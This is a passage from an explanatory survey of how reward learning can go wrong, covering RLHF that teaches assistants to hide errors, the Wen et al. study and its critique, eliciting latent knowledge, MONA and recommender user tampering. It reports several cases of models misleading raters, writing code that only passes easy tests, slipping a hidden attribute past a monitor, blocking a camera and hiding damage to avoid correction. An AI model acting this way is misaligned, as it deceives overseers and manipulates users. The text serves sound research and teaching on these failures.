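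Suppose also that the installation works half the time, and that a rater who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried. Never trying is worth 1 in total and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so she values the silent log at their average, −2. An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so she prefers the silent log to an honest error message.

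If the assistant hides its errors, its work looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 on average but is really worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. If it logs its errors, its work looks worth 3.5 and is worth 3.5. RLHF therefore favours hiding them. The result changes if the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure:

| After installing the driver, the assistant | Even odds: looks worth | Even odds: is worth | Unlikely success, suspicious rater: looks worth | Unlikely success, suspicious rater: is worth |
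|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | −2 | 1 | −4.4 | 1 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 4.5 | 3 | −2.9 | −3.4 |

In the second case, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the rater would then suspect it of hiding a failure. RLHF therefore trains it to attempt another installation that will probably fail, because the error message at least shows the rater that it hid nothing.

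Lang and colleagues define both failures in terms of the rater's errors. Let G(ξ) be the true value of everything that happened, ξ, and G_obs(ξ) the value that the rater expects from what she saw. Her overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ))

E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ))

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it increases the average overestimation and looks better to the rater. Hiding errors at even odds does this, since it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. A policy shows *overjustification* if it reduces the average underestimation but is actually worse than the reference policy. The pointless attempt to install CUDA does this. In the paper's analogy, a PhD student does the same by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did last week, which leaves no time to discuss what to do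 next.

Their main theorem covers cases in which the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees. If the policy that looks best to her is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to her, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. This follows from the definitions, because G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻. A policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less has a larger G_obs − G, so it must have more overestimation (E⁺) or less underestimation (E⁻).

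"Deceptive" here describes an effect, not intent. Training on the rater's comparisons is enough to produce this effect, so the assistant in the example needs no model of her. Her mistake depends on not knowing the assistant's habits. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly which policy the assistant follows, and reasoned perfectly, would value that policy correctly. If the rater in the example knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and always hides its errors, she would read a silent log as a failure.

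### When more comparisons do not help

The designers might try to correct for what the rater can't see. If they knew exactly what she believes when she reads each log, they could search for a reward function that explains her choices given those beliefs. But Lang and colleagues prove that several reward functions may explain her choices equally well, even with unlimited data.

A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's comparisons reveal only the average value she places on the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she thinks them equally likely and values both at 11. She would make the same choices if she valued success with suppressed errors at 111 and success with normal logging at −89. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would train an assistant to suppress errors, even if its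 model of the rater was correct and its data contained no mistakes.

Mathematically, her beliefs form a matrix B, which turns the values G of what happened into the values she expects given what she saw. If a reward function could produce a change G′ in these values, and B·G′ = 0, then no comparison can distinguish G from G + G′. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, and it depends on the task. They find none in a similar example with a different package, so the rater's choices there determine the values up to a constant. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

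Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their examples, with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. In the fourth, the even-odds case above, the assistant kept hiding its errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck. Where ambiguity remains, more comparisons of the same kind will not help, so designers need to let the rater see more or make further assumptions about what she wants.

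### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the first task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers already knew the correct answers and had a full set of tests for the programs.

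They trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot replies, and the other from people's verdicts on arguments of the kind in the task. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters relied on a few simple tests of their own.

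The raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes each time and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters in both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

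| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The raters did not put in less effort after the models were trained. They still used their full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

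Before training, the model often revealed its mistakes, for instance by defending one answer and then switching to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests. One program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

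Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming model may have learned to predict what raters would test. It might also have learned only to pass easy tests, the kind that it was rewarded for passing and that raters wrote. In a further check, they rewarded models for real correctness. Accuracy rose, and the models misled people much less often when they were wrong, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

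### How much of the result came from the setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026) disputes that this was ordinary RLHF. It reports that the original code cut the passages in the question task to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the short and full versions and judged that about 86–88% of the short ones lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passage. The language model being trained could therefore rarely find the right answer, and its reward could depend only on how plausible an argument sounded.

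When they reran the original setup with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They report that accuracy in the original experiment had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

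The passages explain much of this difference, though perhaps not all. When Chandna and colleagues kept their other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer language model or the added reasoning step also mattered.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but they also call their trained model a "model organism", a system that researchers create to study a problem. In their 2024 paper, they had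 presented their methods as standard practice and contrasted them with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be exploited.

The critics have the better case on whether the setup was typical, at least for the question task. But they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. For programming, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problems, they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws accounted for most of the effect. They measured only accuracy, so nobody knows how convincing their improved model was in the 28% of cases where it was still wrong.

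Their findings also fit Lang and colleagues' theory quite well. A reward model with no access to the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator with partial information, and the model trained on its scores learned to sound right. When the evaluator could see the passage, training rewarded correct answers. Human raters usually fall between these two cases because they have access to the evidence but not enough time to read all of it.

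### Planning with a model of the rater

Before ever hiding an error, a planner with a learned model of the rater could predict that a silent log earns −2 while an error message earns −4.

Such a planner might also try to change the beliefs the rater uses to interpret the log. Suppose the installation works half the time, but she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Hiding errors then looks worth only 3.3 to her, compared with 3.5 for logging them. If the assistant first persuades her that it seldom hides anything, and her suspicion drops to 50%, hiding errors will look worth 4.5, which is 1 point more per task than the assistant would get by logging them. Lang and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, in which the rater's observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. They mention an AI system that manages someone's money and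 assures her that her investments are growing when they aren't.

An agent that protects its current reward function, like the one that walks around the user in the gridworld, may also mislead people to avoid correction. A household robot that breaks a vase might throw away the pieces before its owner comes home, because she would make it work more slowly if she found them. She still prefers her china unbroken, but she doesn't slow the robot down because she doesn't know it broke the vase.

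### The human simulator

One response is to ask the agent what really happened. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why this is difficult. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action. Even if the predicted video shows a diamond, the system's internal state might contain the information that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

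The reporter is trained on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on these cases. A *direct translator* puts into words what the AI system's model represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

When the person is right, both reporters give the same answer, so training cannot separate them. They disagree only when the person would be wrong, for example when a picture is in front of the camera. The designers have no correct labels for those cases because they cannot tell that the diamond is gone. The agent that watches the numbered box through a camera faces the same difficulty.

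The designers could add cases in which an ordinary viewer is fooled but experts with extra sensors know the truth. This would rule out a reporter that simulates the ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the experts. The kind of reporter that training produces would then depend on which is easier to learn. If the reporter already has a good model of people, predicting their answers might be easier than translating an unfamiliar representation of the world. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

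### Rewarding the agent's own beliefs

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world, and not on what a sensor shows. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps a summary of everything relevant that it has done and observed. This belief state, B_t, might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Under Hibbard's proposal, the reward function takes B_t as its input:

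R_t = R(B_t; Θ)

An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its lens gains nothing, because it knows what it did and its belief about the real diamonds doesn't change. In the CUDA example, an assistant rewarded in this way would count its hidden failures at −5 instead of −2. Logging errors would then be worth more than hiding them (3.5 versus 3), whatever the rater suspected.

Everitt and colleagues describe another way to prevent tampering with inputs, which is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In their gridworld, one such reward function gives a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. This works, but a designer who could write it would already know how to do the task and could program the agent to do it directly. A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, though it may be easier to use.

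Hibbard's proposal requires that the belief state contain the right information. A model trained to predict future observations doesn't improve its predictions by tracking a fact that will never affect them. In the gridworld, the agent starts with a clear lens and can clear it again by adding a fifth fake object, so storing the locations of the real diamonds helps the model predict later observations. If the pictures could never come off the lens, a model might predict just as well without storing any information about the diamonds behind them.

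The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function still based on the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees such changes may resist them, even when they improve the model, just as it may resist changes to its reward function. Planning as if the model will never change removes this incentive to resist, under similar assumptions, but the agent could still exploit a bad interpretation by getting into belief states that the reward function wrongly scores as success.

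When an agent's belief state is the activity of a large neural network, nobody can write the interpretation of that state by hand. The designers would have to train the interpretation on examples that people have labelled, and it could turn out to be a human simulator. The reward would then again depend on what a person would believe from the evidence she sees, so the agent could still increase its reward by fooling her. Hibbard's remedy therefore depends on solving the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe.

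Wen and colleagues provide some evidence on how hard it is to read a model's internal state. An earlier detector had identified flawed programs almost perfectly from the internal activity of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues adapted the detector to their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. The deliberate training may have left an unusually clear signal. Another possible explanation is that the RLHF-trained model did not represent its programs as wrong. In that case, there was no belief for the detector to find, and a reward based on the model's beliefs would not have discouraged those programs either.

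Basing the reward on what the agent believes, even if that belief is interpreted perfectly, protects only against false appearances. If an agent is rewarded for a viewer's enjoyment of true crime and changes her tastes so that she enjoys it, the agent correctly believes that she does and gets the reward.

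## Short horizons and systems that only predict

A recommender rewarded only for tonight's viewing time gains nothing by spending sixty days changing the gardening viewer's tastes, so an obvious remedy is to stop the system from planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about this. Some had recommended myopic systems, but others had described systems with a one-step horizon that still gain by influencing people. A talk about YouTube's recommender had also suggested that lengthening the horizon removes certain incentives.

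### What a short horizon prevents and what it hides

Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon. A shorter horizon can make some kinds of influence impossible. If changing someone's mind takes at least ten steps, an agent that trains on five steps at a time can never do it during training. A shorter horizon can also make influence less worthwhile, as it did for the planner that looked only 90 days ahead and did not influence the gardening viewer. But a short horizon can leave out the long-term drawbacks of influence, and in those cases the system with the shortest horizon does the most harm.

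Their example of a hidden drawback is clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement than an honest one, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the service's recommendations, and she engages less from then on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gets a reward of 10 for showing a trusting user ordinary news and 15 for showing her clickbait. Once she is disillusioned, it gets 3 for ordinary news and even less for clickbait, and she never regains her trust.

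| Plan | Total over 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait first, then news | 15 | 18 | 21 | 42 |
| News throughout | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| News, with clickbait at the last step | 15 | 25 | 35 | 105 |

A myopic system starts with clickbait, unlike any system that looks further ahead. A planner with a fixed end date still serves clickbait at the last step, when it has no future reward to lose, and so does the best policy in the paper's version. A service that replans every day, always looking at least two days ahead, would never reach that last step.

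The longer horizon helps only because the disillusioned user gives lower rewards. If she clicked just as often while thinking less of the service, her disillusionment wouldn't lower the reward at any horizon. A longer horizon can also bring back the other problem. With the numbers used so far, a service that looked 30 days ahead would avoid both clickbait and the true-crime plan, which breaks even on day 120. But there may be no horizon that avoids every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues list a dozen ways in which the value of influence can vary with the horizon, and in one of them influence increases reward at short and long horizons but not in between. Where influence increases reward within a single step, even the shortest horizon doesn't remove the incentive.

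### A myopic learner inside a longer loop

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that look myopic but still come to sacrifice reward now for reward later. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks would become more accurate if its users became more predictable. If it learns only from its accuracy on the current prediction, it would normally never act on this incentive, and Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden in that case. A change in the training procedure can lead the system to act on the incentive even though the performance measure stays the same.

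The change they studied was population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still learns only from its immediate reward. But a learner whose earlier behaviour has made its surroundings more favourable will do well in the next comparison, so the outer loop copies it.

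Krueger and colleagues built two simple environments to test for this. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action:

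| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent gets 0.5 more reward now by defecting, whatever it did before. But cooperating now adds 1 to its next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers want a myopic learner, which should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

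Learners without an outer loop passed both tests. With population-based training, large populations often failed, especially when the outer loop compared learners frequently. They failed even when it compared learners after every step, so that each comparison covered only one reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the outer loop compares it with the others.

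The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. A Q-learning agent that should have valued only its immediate reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last action, its estimate for cooperating relied heavily on steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting relied heavily on steps that followed defection. This made cooperation look better than it was.

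Companies run a kind of outer loop when they compare versions of a product and keep the best one. A video service might train each version of its recommender only to maximize the minutes people watch that night, and every three months keep the version whose viewers watch the most. If each version has the same viewers for the full three months, one that gets its viewers hooked may win, even though no version planned to do so.

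Krueger and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated news service. A small neural network predicts which type of article a user will click and puts that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article at the top always increases the user's interest in its topic. Types of user who like what they see become more loyal to the service, and others gradually leave.

The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed both faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically narrowing to a single type after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way had changed their users more if accuracy was above about 60%, and less if it was below. Perhaps only fairly capable learners can exploit the opportunity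 to change users. The simulated users change by construction, so the experiment can't show that real users would. It does show that a different training procedure can lead a recommender to change its users more, even with the same performance measure.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward now for more later has moved to another copy by the time the later reward arrives, so the reward goes to the next learner, which may be a competitor. In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to almost the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and a comparison after every step. Swapping did not work well in the simulated news service. The video service could try it by giving each version of the recommender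 different viewers every night. But the method assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another, and groups of viewers do affect one another because viewers talk to each other.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

A system that is truly myopic may be of little use for a task that takes many steps. Farquhar and colleagues try to restore some foresight without letting the agent learn from what happens later. In their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), an overseer scores each action for how useful she expects it to be. The agent then chooses its action a in state s to maximise

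r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the agent's later rewards in place of r^A. A MONA agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose value the overseer recognises in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state and rewards, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all.

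They compared the two methods on three tasks. In each task, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions.

In the programming task, a language model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. The ordinarily trained model received higher rewards than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate, thorough set of tests. This held across ten runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to program badly at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

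In the second task, the model had to rewrite the loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, which predicted the correct decision perfectly. The applicant's cash flow agreed with that decision only 70% of the time. The model from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while the MONA model scored about as well as is possible without it. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost none in either model's output. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

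One applicant earned barely more than she spent. The ordinary model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the form described her as Welsh, but wrote that she had "very little disposable income" when it described her as English. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed it only indirectly. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

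In the third task, set in a gridworld, the agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent earned 1 for each block in the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. It could earn nearly 2 by blocking the camera with one block before pushing both into the hole. An agent with a long optimisation horizon did this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they could still find a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

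An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that such an agent can do more than imitate an expert. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from the position after the agent's action, the agent will perform at least as well as the expert, and with ideal approval its policy is optimal. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for then-current systems and advised developers to try better monitoring first.

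The method also depends on the overseer's goals. If her job is to estimate how much each row of videos will add to the year's watch time, she may correctly predict that sixty days of true crime will increase it, and so approve the first row. An agent with a horizon of one step will then carry out the same plan as the planner with a horizon of a year. MONA guards against plans that the overseer doesn't understand, but not against harmful plans that she understands and approves. It also doesn't help with influence that takes only one step, such as a reply that flatters the user.

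The protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. One of the safest methods is for her to predict how she would finish the task herself and score the action by how much it would help her. This method is also the most restrictive, because the agent can learn only from steps she could build on. The more she relies on actual or simulated outcomes, as with the frozen copy that judged rewritten loan applications, the less protection remains. If she instead used a prediction market to estimate how well the agent will do, a trader who noticed nationality hidden in a loan summary could correctly bet on a high score, and she would unknowingly reward the trick.

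### Forecasts that change what they predict

A more cautious design would take no actions at all and only predict what will happen. But if people read a prediction and react to it, the prediction works like an action. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a formal treatment of this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ for its loss on a data point z. The model's performative risk is

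PR(θ) = E_{z ∼ D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data used to judge them. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it produces. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable model's, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that an optimal model need not be stable.

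Suppose the video service tells a viewer the probability, p, that she will enjoy a new series, and that her expectations affect her enjoyment. She actually enjoys it with probability q = 0.2 + 0.6p. If the service's loss is the squared error of its forecast, its expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the viewer is.

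| Forecast p | Actual probability q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.23 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only stable forecast is 50%, because it is the only one that matches what happens. It also has the highest expected loss. The optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%. Both are wrong by 20 percentage points, but they make the viewer's reaction more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

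The outcome depends on how strongly she reacts. Suppose 50% is still the accurate forecast, but each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual probability by less than half a point. Then 50% is optimal as well as stable. This fits a more general result in *Performative Prediction*, that under certain conditions every stable model comes close to the lowest possible risk.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal in other cases, and they develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. This is sensible if the only concern is the model user's loss. But when the data are people's tastes or beliefs, it means choosing predictions partly for how they change people.

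### When training favours self-fulfilling forecasts

Whether a predictor learns to exaggerate depends on its training method. In repeated risk minimisation, the service fits a model to its data, uses it, then refits it to the new data. If the service first forecasts 100%, viewers enjoy the series 80% of the time. It lowers its forecast to 80%, viewers then enjoy the series 68% of the time, and the figure continues through 61% and 56% towards 50%. Each round fits the model only to data already collected, so the procedure never rewards a forecast for its effect on later data.

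*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes the same distinction for training by small adjustments. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the actual probability is q, and let f(p) be the probability that results from publishing p. If training measures how the score changes with p while holding q fixed at f(p), it can settle only at a forecast that is accurate once published. If it measures how S(p, f(p)) changes when f(p) is allowed to change with p, it accounts for the forecast's effect on people and leads to the forecast with the highest expected score.

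An outer loop could produce the second effect without calculating how people react. If it compared many forecasters, each with its own viewers, one that always forecast 100% would have a lower average loss than one that forecast 50%, so the loop would copy the forecaster that exaggerates.

Some self-fulfilling forecasts are accurate. Suppose a widely trusted forecaster publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the actual probability is 10%. If it is 50% or more, they panic and the probability is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would therefore each match the probability that results from publishing them. Their expected squared errors are 0.09 and about 0.01, so the forecast that minimizes this error is the one that causes the run.

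Repeated retraining would end at whichever of the two it approached. If the forecaster started with data from before anyone read its forecasts, it would start at 10% and stay there. But one bad week could push the forecast above 50%, and later data would seem to confirm it. Training that optimises for the forecast's whole effect would favour the bank run from the start, if it had explored both possibilities or had a model that predicted how depositors would react.

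### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. One proposed remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts is a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody has read. After the oracle produces a forecast, there is a small probability, ε, that a machine seals it, waits for the outcome and calculates the score. Otherwise, people read the forecast and use it.

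If q₀ is the probability of a run when nobody has seen a forecast, the oracle's expected score is ε × S(p, q₀), which does not include f(p), the effect of publishing the forecast. If the scoring rule rewards accuracy, the best forecast is q₀, which is 10% for a bank whose depositors are calm. As with the reward function in the envelope, the reward depends on a situation that the agent's output cannot affect.

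The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. For some questions, that is what people want to know. A driver who receives a collision warning wants to know whether she would crash without it, and the warning has worked if she then avoids the crash. But if rumours have already raised the probability of a bank run to 60%, the oracle will correctly forecast 60%, and publishing that forecast will cause a panic that raises the probability to 99%, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause a run.

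Sealing forecasts also limits how much the oracle learns and how often people can use it. If the draw seals one forecast in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one outcome in a hundred, and in those cases people must manage without its help. Withholding forecasts about television may be acceptable, but withholding medical prognoses is harder to justify. The seal must also be reliable, because an oracle could gain by influencing anyone who might read a sealed forecast.

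Published forecasts can still affect the answers to later, sealed questions. If reading forecasts makes people more predictable, the oracle will score better the next time a forecast goes unread. An oracle that optimizes only its answer to the current question has no incentive to cause this, but an outer loop that keeps the best-scoring of several oracles could select for it. Swapping the oracles between groups of readers might weaken that selection, but only if swapping worked better than it did in the simulated news service.

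## Recommender systems: simulated influence and two remedies

In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, an outer loop favoured recommenders that changed their users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) used their own simulation to show that a single recommender with a long horizon can learn to do this without an outer loop. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes its users' opinions or tastes so that its later recommendations get more clicks.

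### Polarising the users

The recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, one after another, and earns 1 for each click. Each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and each user has a probability of clicking on posts from each source:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
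| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender has no access to these probabilities, only to how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, the recommender can change users in one way. Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by 1% to 10% of its current value, up to a limit of 0.75. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing posts when they get left-wing ones, and the centrist never changes. The rule simplifies a finding from research on real social media users that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more partisan.

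Suppose the recommender had identified the strong-left user from the start, and each right-wing post raised her probability of clicking on a left-wing post by 5.5%, the average effect. Thirty left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. If the recommender instead began with 11 right-wing posts, those would earn only 1.1 clicks, but her probability of clicking on a left-wing post would rise to 0.72. The remaining 19 posts, all left-wing, would then earn 13.7, for a total of 14.8, or 23% more.

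Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges towards the best policy. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to test their reactions to centrist and left-wing content. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist a mixture that matched her original tastes. The same three phases appeared with users who were not part of the training, and retraining the recommender produced much the same policy each time.

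The paper plots the reward but gives no figure for the gain, which seems to have been small. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the posts and then stuck to whichever source had the best click rate, earned about as much reward. The learned recommender could not collect the full 23%, because it first had to find out which side the user was on. The crude recommender also polarised people a little by accident. Its ten random posts would include about three right-wing ones, enough to raise the strong-left user's 0.4 to about 0.48.

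Evans and Kasirzadeh find the near-tie worrying because training kept producing the policy that tampers with users, even though a policy that mostly doesn't would have earned about as much. But the near-tie also suggests that a company might lose little by giving up user tampering. The simulation can't show how much a real company would lose, because that depends on how strongly real users react, and the researchers chose how strongly the simulated users would react.

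### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Leaving users' tastes out of the program does not remove the incentive to change them. Evans and Kasirzadeh explain why with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Tastes therefore affect future clicks even if no variable in the program represents them, and posts can still affect clicks by changing users' opinions.

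User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender could gain by changing a user's tastes. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, it does something it would not have learned from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect tastes. For example, a recommender trained in that world would have no reason to show a left-wing user a long run of right-wing posts.

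Evans and Kasirzadeh also claim that the remedies for tampering with a reward function do not prevent user tampering. Those remedies stop an agent from gaining by changing how its behaviour is scored, but in this simulation the scoring never changes, since a click is worth 1 both before and after the user becomes polarised. An agent would still polarise her if it scored plans by its current reward function, or by the one it would have learned under a safe policy.

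Treating the user's tastes as the reward function doesn't make the remedies fit the problem, because the results of Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward parameters affect the world only through the agent's own actions. That can be true of a number in a computer's memory, but a viewer's tastes also determine what she watches next and what she tells her friends to watch. Suppose the video service saves a model of what the gardening viewer liked in January and uses it to score whatever she watches for the rest of the year. The service would gain nothing by turning her into a fan of true crime, but it would gain by preventing her from developing new tastes, because she would then keep choosing programmes that the saved model scores highly.

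The claim is therefore right about the remedies as they stood. An early version of the paper went further, concluding that a recommender built solely with reinforcement learning must be unsafe or "almost certainly commercially unviable", because safety would require a measure of success that ignores engagement. A later version recommends that developers be very cautious until they have workable safeguards. It suggests combining several models. Those representing other parties, such as content creators, would plan ahead, while the one representing the user would not. This may not be enough, because a model that plans ahead for creators who want views could also gain by changing what users like.

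### Learning from past clicks how tastes move

Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the rule by which their simulated users' preferences change, but a company would have to discover the rule for its own users, preferably before releasing a new recommender to them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose learning the rule from records of what past recommenders offered people and what those people chose.

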